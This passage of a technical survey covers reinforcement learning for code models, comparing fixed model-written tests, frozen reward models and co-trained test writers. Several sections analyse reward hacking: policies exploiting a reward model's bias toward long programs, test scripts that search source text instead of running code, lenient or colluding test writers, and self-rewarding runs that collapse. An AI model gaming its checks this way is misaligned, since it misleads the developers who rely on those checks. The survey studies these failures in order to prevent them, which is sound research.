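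The loss of hard problems should carry over to reinforcement learning with a fixed suite, because it happens before training starts. Wrongly rejecting a correct program probably does more harm in reinforcement learning than in fine-tuning. In fine-tuning, the program is left out of the dataset and another can replace it, whereas a GRPO update can make the correct answer less likely.

Their advice to relax the pass mark is harder to transfer to reinforcement learning. Accepting solutions that passed 60% to 80% of the tests generally worked better than requiring 100%. A strong model wrote those solutions, so when one failed a test, the test itself may often have been wrong. A weaker policy's near-correct programs are more likely to contain real bugs, and giving them full reward would reinforce those bugs. Even in fine-tuning, on one difficult benchmark, relaxing the pass mark helped only when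 the tests were good, and it lowered the score by half a point with the simplest tests.

The word "ceiling" also suggests that a policy will stop improving once it reaches the level of the model behind its tests. Gureja and colleagues didn't test this, since their trained model was much smaller than DeepSeek-V3. AceCoder's policies don't appear to have reached such a limit. Its 7-billion-parameter coding model rose from an average of 55.2 to 55.9 on benchmarks where Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which checked the tests, averaged 62.6, so training closed only about a tenth of the gap. Training may have been too short, or the tests may have captured only a small part of what the checking model could do.

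### Tasks in whole repositories

The datasets above consist mostly of self-contained functions and contest programs. Working in a software repository also requires a model to read existing files, run commands and make changes that fit the rest of the code. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy on such repository tasks with model-written tests that stayed fixed during training.

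For each task, an AI agent picks a feature in an open-source project, removes the code behind it and describes the missing behaviour. An agent then writes tests for the feature and runs the original code to find the expected results. The data are not fully synthetic, because the expected results come from existing code, as they come from human solutions in HardTestGen. The dataset has 5,545 tasks from 3,185 codebases in 23 programming languages. The median reference solution adds or deletes 142 lines.

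Tests for a repository can easily be too strict, because the task description leaves open many details of a correct solution. If the description asks for a certain type of error, for example, a test should check the type but not the exact wording of the message. An agent reviews every assertion and replaces or removes any that check for details the description doesn't specify.

The pipeline then checks that the tests fail on the code without the feature and pass on the original code. This check is easy to pass, since almost any test of a missing feature will fail. In a more informative check, a coding agent attempts each task four times, and a reviewing agent looks for wrong solutions that passed and correct ones that failed. The pipeline drops tasks with faulty tests and tasks that a frontier model always or never solves.

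Ye and colleagues trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 on these tasks with GRPO and an all-or-nothing reward. It improved on all five outside benchmarks, including these three:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (repairing software issues) | 10.0% | 21.7% |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 (working in a command line) | 63.7% | 72.2% |
| ProgramBench (building whole programs) | 4.5% | 21.5% |

The ProgramBench figure is the share of programs that passed at least 95% of their tests. The policy also made more requests to read or search the code before its first edit, rising from an average of 27 early in training to 40 late in training. It did more of this on three of the outside benchmarks too, which suggests that it learned more than how to satisfy these particular tests.

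Filtering mattered more than quantity. Ye and colleagues also trained on about 8,000 tasks that had skipped cleaning and filtering. The filtered dataset beat this larger one by 4.59 points on DeepSWE but by only 0.59 on SWE-bench Pro, another repository benchmark. On DeepSWE, training on just 1,000 filtered tasks gave a slightly higher score than using the 8,000 unfiltered ones. The filters removed tasks that were too easy or too hard as well as those with bad tests, so the gain isn't due to better tests alone.

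Ye and colleagues also report that training on more filtered tasks gave better results, with DeepSWE scores of 17.57% for 1,000 tasks, 19.05% for 3,000 and 21.70% for the full set. The gain of 2.65 points from 3,000 tasks to the full set may be chance. The learning curves for this comparison end at step 70, and at 32 tasks per step a run would have used only 2,240 tasks by then, so it would not have exhausted either set. The lead of 4.59 points over the unfiltered tasks is larger than this gain, but the lead of 0.59 points is not.

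In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a much larger collection of 807,693 tasks from changes that developers had submitted to GitHub projects. For each task, an agent writes a script that must fail on the old code and pass on the corrected code. Some scripts met this condition by searching the source files for the corrected lines without running the code. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scripts for 320 sample changes, 85% met the condition, but only 78% also passed a check for such shortcuts. A model therefore inspects every script and rejects those that use them.

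Reinforcement learning on these tasks raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from about 32% to 42% on a multilingual benchmark of repository issues. Some of the scripts run the developers' own tests and others run tests the agent wrote, but Chen and colleagues don't report separate results for the two kinds.

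## Reward models and test generators trained first and then frozen

Developers can also use tests and their results to train another model, which they freeze before use. This model can be a reward model, which takes a problem and a program and returns a score without running the program. It can also be a specialised test writer, a small model fine-tuned to write tests, which then run as usual.

Most of the evidence about these models comes from best-of-N sampling, in which a policy writes N programs for a problem and a scorer picks one. The policy's weights don't change, so it doesn't learn to write programs that score well. Reinforcement learning is a harder test of the scorer because it trains the policy to write whatever the scorer rewards.

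### AceCode-RM: a score learned from test results

Zeng and colleagues used the tests in AceCode-87K to train a reward model called AceCode-RM. They sampled 16 programs per question from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, ran them on the question's tests, and formed pairs of a better and a worse program. Each pair had to meet three conditions:

- The better program passes more than 80% of the tests.
- Its pass rate is more than 40 percentage points above the worse program's.
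- The worse program passes at least one test.

They added the last condition because programs often failed every test over a small syntax error or a missing package. About 307,000 pairs, from 46,618 of the 87,149 questions, met all three conditions.

The reward model starts as the same Qwen model, with an added layer that turns its internal state at the end of the program into one number, R(x, y), for question x and program y. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which for a better program y⁺ and a worse program y⁻ is

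loss = −log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the first program is better. If the better program scores 2.0 and the worse one 0.5, the probability is 82% and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 18% and the loss is 1.70, so the update is much stronger. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score would leave the loss unchanged.

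The conditions for forming pairs reduce the harm from individual bad tests. In the earlier question about the second-largest distinct value, the faulty program passed all 16 tests and the correct one passed 15. Their pass rates are too close for the two programs to form a pair, so the reward model doesn't learn to prefer the faulty one.

But the conditions also exclude the hardest comparisons. The worse program in a pair must pass fewer than 60% of the tests, so a program that passes 90% can appear only as the better one. The reward model therefore never trains on a pair that ranks a program with one failure below a program with none, although an all-or-nothing reward depends on that difference.

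### Choosing among finished programs

Zeng and colleagues tested two sizes of AceCode-RM on three policies. The scores are averages over the same nine benchmark results as in their training runs.

| Policy | Single most likely program | Best of 64, 7B reward model | Best of 64, 32B reward model | Perfect choice from 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.8 | 38.6 | 41.7 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9 | 49.3 | 49.8 | 72.3 |
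| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 55.2 | 57.8 | 59.2 | 78.9 |

The weaker policies gained most. The Qwen policy gained only 2.6 points from the smaller reward model, which started from the same Qwen model and was trained on its programs. Choosing a correct program whenever one was available would have gained almost 24 points, so the reward model failed to choose one on most of the problems where the policy's usual answer was wrong but a correct program was available.

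With 16 programs per question from the Llama policy, three general-purpose reward models averaged between 37.3 and 42.5, compared with 47.7 for AceCode-RM.

Zeng and colleagues tested agreement filtering directly in the same setup by training another reward model on the unfiltered tests and comparing the two with 16 programs per question. Filtering raised the average score from 45.2 to 47.7 for the Llama policy and from 56.6 to 57.6 for the Qwen policy. The Qwen policy's score rose by 3.2 points on LiveCodeBench but fell by 3.0 on the stricter version of HumanEval.

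Filtering probably helps partly because wrong tests can disqualify correct programs. If a quarter of a question's tests have wrong expected outputs, a correct program passes only 75% of them and can't be the better program in any pair. The comparison covered only best-of-N, so it doesn't show how much filtering helps when the tests reward a policy directly.

### AceCode-RM as a training reward

In their reinforcement learning experiments, Zeng and colleagues trained each policy twice, once with the 7B reward model and once with the tests themselves.

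| Starting model | Before | After, with reward model | After, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |

The two rewards worked about equally well for the instruct models, but the tests were clearly better for the base model. Training it with the reward model raised HumanEval from 61.6% to 83.5%, nearly as much as the tests did, but lowered LiveCodeBench from 28.7% to 25.7%. Both scores on the full BigCodeBench also fell by more than three points.

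Zeng and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which a policy learns to raise its score without getting better at the task. The benchmark results fit this explanation but can't establish it alone, because the reward model may have scored the base model's programs inaccurately from the start. Its training pairs came from an instruct model and left out every program that failed all its tests, which a base model probably writes often. Comparing scores with test results at several points in the run would help separate the two explanations, since under reward hacking the scores should start out reasonably accurate and become less so.

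### Why a good ranking isn't enough

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) shows that best-of-N results can reveal little about how well a reward model will work in training. The researchers trained reward models to judge attempts at fixing issues in software repositories. Two early versions raised best-of-N results by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When the two were used as training rewards, the first produced steady improvement, but the second made the run collapse.

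Best-of-N uses only the top score, while GRPO uses every score in the group. Suppose two reward models, A and B, score the same four programs as follows:

| Program | Score from A | Advantage | Score from B | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First correct program | 0.9 | +1.13 | 0.9 | +1.27 |
| Second correct program | 0.8 | +0.85 | 0.3 | −1.50 |
| First wrong program | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.7 | +0.35 |
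| Second wrong program | 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.6 | −0.12 |

Both would choose the first correct program, so their best-of-N results are identical. But training with B makes the second correct program much less likely and one of the wrong programs more likely.

Shum and colleagues therefore recommend two further measurements. One is the AUC, the chance that a random correct attempt scores higher than a random wrong one. The other is calibration. In a well-calibrated model, about 90% of the attempts that score 0.9 are correct. The reward model that trained well had an AUC 0.095 higher than the other's and was about three times better calibrated. Two reward models are too few to show which property mattered. AUC seems the more likely cause if the scores go through GRPO, because GRPO removes any error that shifts or stretches all the scores in a group equally.

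More training data improved both properties. A reward model trained on 500 examples had a calibration error about seven times as large as one trained on 100,000. With fewer than 5,000 examples, best-of-N results could get worse as the number of attempts rose, because a single wrong attempt with a very high score would be chosen over correct ones. The final model, SWE-RM, has 30 billion parameters. Using it in the reward raised the share of issues solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repository issues, by three percentage points compared with tests alone.

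### CodeScaler

Zhu and colleagues designed their reward model, CodeScaler, for reinforcement learning as well as best-of-N. They first trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on DeepCoder, the collection of mostly contest problems with trusted tests, and saved the programs it wrote. They discarded the programs from the first 100 of the 250 steps and made 52,574 pairs from the rest. A program counted as good if it passed every test and bad otherwise, so these pairs, unlike AceCode-RM's, can contrast a correct program with a near-correct one.

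They also added pairs in which the bad program answered a different problem, equal to about 30% of the data. This teaches the reward model to check that a program addresses the question. They then fine-tuned SkyworkRM, a general-purpose reward model built on Qwen3-8B, on the pairs.

When CodeScaler rewards a policy, a syntax check accepts an answer only if it contains a single block of code that Python can parse. Reward shaping then gives rejected answers 0 and accepted answers ln(1 + eᶻ), where z is CodeScaler's raw score. This formula barely changes high scores but makes negative ones positive, so −2 becomes about 0.13. Without it, a program that parses but scores −2 would earn less than a rejected answer.

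The table compares CodeScaler with all-or-nothing rewards from the tests in each dataset, using the average over the same four benchmarks as before.

| Training problems | 8B model, tests → CodeScaler | 14B model, tests → CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | 37.01 → 38.56 | 39.12 → 43.35 |
| KodCode | 33.54 → 35.26 | 37.73 → 39.44 |
| rStar-Coder | 35.43 → 36.07 | 38.42 → 40.60 |

Most of the differences are small enough to be chance in a single run. But CodeScaler did better in all six comparisons, which would happen only about one time in 64 if the two rewards were equally good.

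Zhu and colleagues attribute the gains to CodeScaler's more detailed reward, which still ranks the programs in a group when all of them fail their tests. On KodCode and rStar-Coder, CodeScaler also has an advantage over the tests because it learned from DeepCoder's trusted tests.

An experiment with different labels suggests that this advantage matters a lot. Zhu and colleagues made a second reward model from a training run on KodCode, whose tests GPT-4o wrote. They used both reward models to train the 8B model on rStar-Coder's problems.

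| Reward | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| rStar-Coder's own tests | 23.30 | 29.44 | 13.19 |
| Reward model with KodCode labels | 23.79 | 28.19 | 11.58 |
| Reward model with DeepCoder labels | 24.50 | 30.75 | 15.95 |

The reward model trained on KodCode labels did worse than rStar-Coder's tests on two of the three benchmarks, so a more detailed reward was not enough to beat model-written tests here. The labels may not explain the whole difference, because KodCode's problems also differ from DeepCoder's and are probably easier.

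The case for strict labels is weaker. When a program instead counted as good if it passed more than 70% of its tests, training gave an average of 37.94, compared with 38.56 for strict labels. The whole deficit came from MBPP, and the looser labels gave better results on CodeContests and Codeforces.

### Rival reward models that declined or collapsed

Zhu and colleagues also trained policies on DeepCoder with SkyworkRM or AceCode-RM as the reward model. The 8B model scored 29.33 with SkyworkRM and 33.19 with AceCode-RM, well below its 37.01 with DeepCoder's tests. The 14B model scored 35.08 with SkyworkRM, 38.17 with AceCode-RM and 39.12 with the tests. All four policies trained with reward models still scored higher than the untrained models.

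SkyworkRM did worse partly because it lacked the syntax check and reward shaping. Adding them raised the 8B model's result from 29.3 to 32.0. Replacing SkyworkRM with CodeScaler raised the result to 38.6, so most of the improvement came from the new training pairs.

The differences grew when Zhu and colleagues added 20,000 problems that GPT-4o had written without tests. With SkyworkRM, the policy's answers became extremely long, the scores dropped quickly and the run collapsed. With AceCode-RM, performance declined throughout. With CodeScaler, training remained stable and the score reached 39.60, about a point more than with DeepCoder's problems alone. That extra point could be chance, but the stable run at least shows that a reward model can support training on problems that have no tests.

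During SkyworkRM's collapse, the scores fell as the programs got worse, which suggests that the updates had become unstable. The collapse doesn't look like ordinary reward hacking, which would have raised the scores.

### What a frozen reward model can get wrong

A frozen reward model, like a fixed test suite, can't co-adapt with the policy because it doesn't change during training. But the policy can still learn which features of a program raise the score.

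CodeScaler has at least one bias that a policy could exploit. When the program it scored highest in a group was wrong, that program was on average 28% longer than correct top-scoring programs and contained 37% more algorithmic keywords. Some of the lowest-scoring programs were correct, and these were often short.

In one example, the input is a row of black and white balls, written as ones and zeros, and the task is to count the swaps of neighbouring balls needed to move all the black ones to the right. A correct 278-character program scored about 4.0. A wrong 661-character program, which counts the swaps needed to move the black balls to the left, scored about 7.5. One short test is enough to tell them apart, because for the row 100 the right answer is 2 and the longer program returns 0.

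If a reward model favors long programs, a policy could gain from writing them on every problem, whereas a gap in a fixed test suite usually helps on only one. Training therefore has many more chances to reinforce writing long programs. This did not visibly happen with CodeScaler, since the policy kept improving in the 650-step run described earlier. But that run used only one policy and one dataset, and a longer run or a stronger policy might exploit the bias.

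### Scoring is faster than testing

A reward model also takes less time. Zhu and colleagues compared CodeScaler with the test writer that Wang and colleagues had trained together with a policy. Each method chose among eight programs for each of 467 Codeforces problems, and the test writer wrote eight tests per problem to do so.

| Step | Tests | CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the tests | 979 seconds | – |
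| Running the programs | 517 seconds | – |
| Scoring the programs | – | 146 seconds |
| Average per problem | 3.20 seconds | 0.31 seconds |

CodeScaler was about ten times faster than the other method and chose correct programs about as often. This speedup excludes the time to write the programs, which is the same for both methods, so the overall speedup is smaller.

The reward model's speed advantage is also smaller over a fixed suite, because the tests already exist when training starts. They only need to be run, which takes 517 seconds, about 3.5 times as long as scoring with the reward model. Real suites often have many more than eight tests, which increases the difference in time, but tests can run on CPUs while a reward model needs a GPU.

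### CodeRM-8B: a small model that writes tests

In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CodeRM-8B to write unit tests. They started with coding questions that had reference solutions and removed questions that are hard to test, such as those involving random numbers or network access. Llama-3.1-70B then wrote tests for each remaining question. If a reference solution failed a test, Llama received the error and corrected the test's expected output.

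Ma and colleagues then removed weak tests, which were those that failed to reject faulty programs written by a less capable model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to produce the remaining tests when given a question and a program. Removing the weak tests raised the fine-tuned model's best-of-N result on the stricter version of HumanEval from 69.7% to 71.1%.

In use, CodeRM-8B writes 100 tests for a problem, and the program that passes the most is the final choice. Each test can contain several cases, all of which a program must pass. More tests made the judgments more accurate. The table gives the share of a Llama policy's programs that each test writer classified correctly:

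| Test writer | One test | 100 tests combined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 74.2% |
| CodeRM-8B | 69.6% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 73.7% | 78.3% |

A single test by the 70-billion-parameter model was better than one by CodeRM-8B, but in sets of 100, the smaller model's tests were better. Ma and colleagues suggest that its tests are more varied. Extra tests helped most on hard problems.

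Ma and colleagues tested CodeRM-8B on four policies, with 100 programs per problem. On the stricter version of HumanEval, the weakest policy, Llama-3-8B, gained most, rising from 53.6% to 72.0%, while the strongest, GPT-4o-mini, rose from 83.0% to 86.4%. On the harder LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-4o-mini gained most, from 34.8% to 39.2%, while Llama-3-8B rose from 12.0% to 15.2%.

Adding tests eventually made the choice of program worse on about 10% of the HumanEval problems, and on 37% of the hardest fifth. Ma and colleagues call this reward hacking, although no policy was learning from the tests. The earlier formula for rewards that count passed tests shows how it can happen. If a wrong program is more likely than a correct one to pass each new test, adding tests makes the wrong choice more likely.

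CodeRM-8B also reads a candidate program before writing its tests, which risks copying the program's mistakes. In a printed training example, the question asks for the expected return of a financial trade, and the test calculates the expected output with the same formula as the program, so it would not catch a mistake in that formula. One of the test's cases is supposed to have a positive return, but its numbers give −45.

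Ma and colleagues used CodeRM-8B only to choose among finished programs, not to train a policy. In the closest experiment with a trained test writer, Wang and colleagues used their finished model's tests as the reward for training a base model. They report gains competitive with those from trusted tests.

There is also evidence that CodeRM-8B is too weak for newer policies. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied it to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*. The model solved 24.1% of contest problems from TACO on its first attempt. Using CodeRM-8B's tests to choose among 16 programs gave 23.7%, no better than choosing at random, while using a general-purpose reward model gave 31.1%. CodeRM-8B's tests did help on LiveCodeBench, raising the result from 37.0% to 41.7%.

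One of their explanations is that CodeRM-8B started from a weaker model than the policy. The comparison also put CodeRM-8B at a disadvantage, because it wrote only one test per program, or 16 per TACO problem instead of the 100 that Ma and colleagues used. Still, a policy that improves during training could likewise become stronger than a frozen test writer.

### Frozen but not independent

CodeScaler is closely related to the policies it rewards. It started from a reward model based on Qwen3-8B and was trained on programs that Qwen3-8B-Base wrote for DeepCoder's problems. The main experiment then used it to reward Qwen3-8B-Base on the same problems.

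The labels came from tests, which offers some protection because the reward model learned to give low scores to the kinds of programs that failed when the earlier policy misread a problem. But when DeepCoder's tests missed a mistake, the reward model learned to give it a high score. A new policy with the same starting weights will probably make many of the same mistakes, including ones the reward model scores highly.

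The relationship also makes CodeScaler's accuracy harder to judge. It scored a correct program above a wrong one 87.9% of the time, but Zhu and colleagues measured this on programs that Qwen3-8B-Base wrote for DeepCoder's problems, the same model and problems that supplied the training pairs. CodeScaler did help models from other families in best-of-N selection, raising a DeepSeek model from 18.4% to 25.1% on CodeContests and a Llama model from 15.9% to 21.8%. However, every policy trained with it was a Qwen model.

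A reward model can do worse on policies unlike those it was trained on. SWE-RM was trained mainly on attempts by Qwen's coding models. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) compared it with a new method for choosing among attempts. SWE-RM trailed that method by 3.8 points when the policy was a Qwen model and by 6.0 points when it was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The gap was larger with Nemotron, as expected, but two policies are too few to show that the model family caused the difference.

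A reward model's skill at coding can matter more than its familiarity with the policy's programs. Zeng and colleagues also built a version of AceCode-RM from Llama-3.1-8B. When choosing among programs written by Llama-3.1-8B, this version averaged 41.6, while the version built from a Qwen coding model averaged 47.7. A developer who wants an independent reward model therefore needs one that is from a different model family than the policy and is also good at coding.

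A scorer trained in advance also can't learn from the policy's later mistakes. In *ExecuCritic*, Cao and He (2026) trained a model to predict test results and used its scores to supplement the tests. A policy trained on tests alone averaged 44.9% on six benchmarks. The average rose to 46.2% when they trained the scorer before the policy, and to 48.3% when they updated both together.

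## Frozen and co-trained test writers compared

The scorer that Cao and He updated only predicted test results, but Code-A1 allows a similar comparison with tests that are run. In that paper, Wang and colleagues trained policies of three sizes on a fixed test suite, in self-play (one model writes both the programs and the tests), and against a separate test writer that learns to break the policy's programs.

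### How Code-A1 rewards its two models

The policy and the test writer start from the same Qwen2.5-Coder model. For each question, the policy writes eight programs. The test writer reads each program and writes eight suites of five tests for it, predicting the outputs. The system then runs the inputs on a reference solution. It discards duplicates and inputs that cause errors, and replaces wrong predictions with the reference solution's output.

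When a program fails a test, the test goes into the Mistake Book, a store of past failures for each question. Each failure adds one to the test's count, each later pass subtracts one, and the test is removed when its count reaches zero. The policy's programs run on the stored tests whenever the question comes up again, which discourages the policy from repeating old bugs.

Let H be the share of stored tests that a program passes, N the share of new tests it passes, and V the share of a suite's tests that are valid and have correctly predicted outputs. The rewards are

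policy = (H + N) / 2

test writer = ½ × V + ½ × (H − N + 1) / 2

For the policy, N is an average over all eight suites. If the store is empty, the policy's reward is N, and the last fraction in the test writer's reward becomes 1 − N.

Suppose a program passes 60% of the stored tests. The test writer receives a reward of 0.85 for five valid tests if the program passes only one of them, and 0.65 for five trivial tests that the program passes. It receives 0.55 for five hard tests if only two have correct predictions. The test writer therefore does best with tests that are both hard and correct.

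### Scores at three model sizes

The policies trained for 111 steps on 9,688 hard questions from KodCode. The scores are averages over HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, with 32 attempts per problem.

| Policy size | Untrained | Fixed tests | Self-play | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3B | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7B | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

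Code-A1 beat the fixed tests by 0.72, 1.01 and 0.35 points at the three model sizes. Training with the fixed tests produced 81% to 87% of Code-A1's improvement over the untrained models. Code-A1's leads are smaller than the typical difference of almost two points that Plesner and colleagues found between runs with identical tests, and Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs. Code-A1 did score higher on every benchmark at every size. But benchmark results for the same model tend to rise and fall together, and if the two methods were equally good, Code-A1 would still lead at all three sizes about one time in eight.

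GPT-4o wrote KodCode's tests, so the baseline suite comes from a frozen model that is stronger than the policies and belongs to a different family, although Wang and colleagues describe the suite as human-annotated. The experiment compares this suite with tests from a co-trained writer no larger than the policy, and can't show how either would compare with tests by human experts.

Code-A1 also runs each program on more tests, up to 40 new ones, while a KodCode suite has 7.5 on average. The number of tests alone probably doesn't explain the lead, because the self-play runs also used eight new suites per question and did no better than the fixed tests.

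Code-A1 depends on frozen material too, because it checks every new test against KodCode's reference solution, which GPT-4o also wrote. A bug in that solution could do more harm here than in a fixed suite. Suppose the reference solution for the second-largest distinct value counts duplicates separately. A test that expects 5 for [5, 5, 3] then counts as valid, and every correct program fails it. The test writer gets a higher reward for this test than for a good one that correct programs pass, so training encourages it to choose such inputs. The Mistake Book then keeps the test until enough programs give the wrong answer. GPT-4o's fixed suite would contain the same bad test only if GPT-4o had happened to choose such an input. Wang and colleagues don't report how often their test writer exploited bugs in the reference solutions.

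### Freezing the tests of a co-trained writer

Wang and colleagues also examined whether the tests have to change during training. They had three versions of the 1.5B test writer produce fixed suites, then trained a new 1.5B policy on each version's suites.

| Source of the tests | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained writer, fixed | 55.40 |
| Writer fine-tuned to imitate KodCode's tests, fixed | 56.22 |
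| Writer trained in Code-A1, fixed | 56.75 |
| GPT-4o (KodCode), fixed | 56.23 |
| Code-A1, new tests throughout training | 56.95 |

Code-A1 scored 0.72 points higher than training with KodCode's suite, and training with frozen tests from the co-trained writer scored 0.52 points higher. If these differences are real, most of the advantage came from a better test writer, and only 0.2 points came from adapting the tests while the policy learned. Both figures are small enough to be chance.

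Even the untrained writer's suite raised the policy's score from 51.21 to 55.40. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they used reference solutions to correct the tests in this experiment. They probably did, because the untrained writer produced a correct test only 18% of the time on a separate benchmark, and a suite with so many wrong expected outputs would be unlikely to improve the policy.

Other runs removed one part of Code-A1 at a time, again with the 1.5B models:

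| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full Code-A1 | 56.95 |
| Test writer supplies inputs but no predicted outputs | 56.59 |
| No Mistake Book | 55.78 |
| Test writer can't see the policy's program | 55.00 |

Hiding the program from the test writer lowered Code-A1's score by almost two points, leaving it more than a point below the fixed GPT-4o suite. Code-A1's lead over a frozen writer therefore seems to depend on reading the policy's current programs. A frozen model could also read each program and write tests for it. Wang and colleagues did not try this, which would separate the value of reading the code from the value of training the writer.

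Leaving out the predicted outputs made little difference to the policy, because the reference solution supplies the expected outputs. But it made the test writer worse at predicting outputs by itself, which matters if a developer later wants to use the test writer on questions without reference solutions.

### What keeps co-trained tests correct

Most of the other co-trained systems also rely on something fixed outside the training loop:

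| System | Who writes the tests | What the tests depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Code-A1 | a separate model | fixed reference solutions |
| CURE | the policy | fixed trusted tests |
| ATGen | a separate model | fixed reference solutions and human-written tests |
| Sol-Ver | the policy | agreement between the model's own programs and tests |
| ZeroCoder | the policy | agreement, with 10 labelled problems in one version |

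*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* presents CURE, a system that rewards programs only for passing trusted tests. Those tests also divide the programs into correct and wrong ones, and CURE uses this division to reward each new test. If every correct program passes the new test, the test earns one point for each wrong program it rejects. If any correct program fails, the test loses one point for each wrong program it accepts. With six correct and ten wrong programs, a test that accepts all six correct ones and rejects seven wrong ones earns 7, while a test that accepts every program earns 0.

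CURE needs no ground-truth code, as Wang and colleagues say, but it does use trusted tests, which the review *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) counts as reference supervision. CURE is therefore better evidence that a policy can learn to write tests than that tests which change during training can replace a fixed reward. The earlier experiment with the finished test writer is more relevant, because a 4B writer supplied the tests for a 14B policy and those tests roughly matched trusted ones.

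*ATGen* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains a test writer on faulty programs written by GPT-4o-mini. The test writer earns a reward when a reference solution confirms its predicted output and the faulty program fails the test. To keep the task difficult, the system samples more programs from GPT-4o-mini, looking for one that passes the test writer's latest test but fails the human-written tests. GPT-4o-mini's weights never change, so only the choice of programs adapts.

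Replacing bugs that had become too easy added little. The untrained 7B model wrote a correct test that exposed the bug for 14.4% of the faulty programs. Training on a fixed collection of bugs raised this to 34.0%, and replacing the easy bugs raised it to 37.0%, so the fixed collection gave 87% of the improvement.

ATGen also shows why reference solutions are useful for hard tests. When Li and colleagues rewarded the test writer separately for correct outputs and for inputs that break programs, 63% of its inputs exposed a bug once the reference solution supplied the output, but the writer predicted the right output for only 45% of its tests. When they rewarded only tests that met both conditions, 48% of the inputs exposed a bug and 68% of the outputs were right. The share of tests that were both correct and bug-exposing was about 30% under both rewards.

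Li and colleagues then used ATGen's tests to reward a 3B policy, which did better than policies trained with tests from two weaker writers. With the untrained Qwen writer, the total reward levelled off at about 0.7. Two of the reward's three equally weighted parts covered only formatting and had reached 1, so the policy was passing only about 10% of the tests. Many of those tests probably had wrong expected outputs, because the same writer predicted the right output only 27% of the time in the earlier evaluation. The experiment did not include a policy trained on human-written tests, so it can't show how close ATGen's tests come to human-written ones as a reward.

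A test writer does not have to predict outputs. *ACE* (2026) has a single model alternate between writing programs and writing inputs meant to break them, and uses the results alongside those from trusted tests.

### Evidence of collusion

Code-A1 assumes that collusion would occur but does not test this. Its self-play runs left the programs out of the test-writing prompt, so they can't show whether collusion would have occurred with the programs visible. Nunez and Najafirad likewise argue from the form of the reward that permissiveness collapse would occur.

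Code-A1 provides direct evidence that a badly chosen reward produces lenient tests. When Wang and colleagues rewarded its test writer only for validity, it converged on trivial tests, because those were the easiest valid tests to write. The writer wasn't colluding with the policy, since it was a separate model and received no reward when the policy passed.

The CURE paper measured a similar effect by giving a test full reward whenever all the correct programs passed it. After 100 steps, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the correct tests, compared with 36.5% under CURE's usual reward. The paper gives no figure from before training, so the simpler reward may have made the tests more lenient or just improved them less.

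The clearest measurement of training drifting away from correctness comes from a different task. In *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), one model invented Python programs and predicted what they would print. It sampled 16 answers per program, and training rewarded each one by the fraction of the 16 that matched it. Within about 200 steps, nearly all the answers agreed and nearly all were wrong. Accuracy fell from about 14% to below 1%.

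The same reward worked when a fixed filter admitted only programs that ran successfully and printed the same output twice. Accuracy then rose to 67%, close to the 71% reached when the reward used the true outputs. Without the filter, training collapsed even when the reward used the true outputs, because the model began writing programs whose output changed from run to run. Admitting just 5% of the programs that failed the check raised the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy from 0.16 to 0.44, although accuracy on separate problems did not drop until a much larger share was admitted.

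These results show that a model can raise its own reward while getting worse, and that a fixed check can prevent this. The closest equivalents to such a check in test writing are input validators and reference solutions. But predicting outputs differs from writing tests, and a test writer that must also reject faulty programs gains less from agreement.

Systems that write real tests without trusted answers have not collapsed in this way. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Solve and Verify*, trained Sol-Ver, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, for three rounds. In each round, the model wrote programs and tests, learned from those that agreed, and then learned to prefer them to the ones that didn't. The results after each round were:

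| Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench problems solved | 18.2% | 26.0% | 26.4% | 27.2% |
| Expected outputs predicted correctly, LiveCodeBench | 20.1% | 37.1% | 40.7% | 41.5% |
| Faulty programs accepted, LiveCodeBench | 20.8% | 19.3% | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| Faulty programs accepted, MBPP | 12.8% | 10.3% | 10.1% | 9.6% |

The tests accepted fewer faulty programs, whereas they should have accepted more if the programs and tests had co-adapted. However, the faulty programs all came from the untrained model, so the figures could leave out mistakes that the trained model and its tests had come to share. Three rounds may also be too few for a slow drift to appear. Lin and colleagues also chose tests that covered more branches and had varied outputs, because a program could otherwise pass by always returning the same value.

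*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning without trusted answers. A fixed rule selects programs and tests that agree with each other. A new test earns reward if a selected program passes it and slightly altered copies of that program fail it. Without any labelled problems, this method raised a 7B coding model's score for writing programs by 14.5% relative to its starting score.

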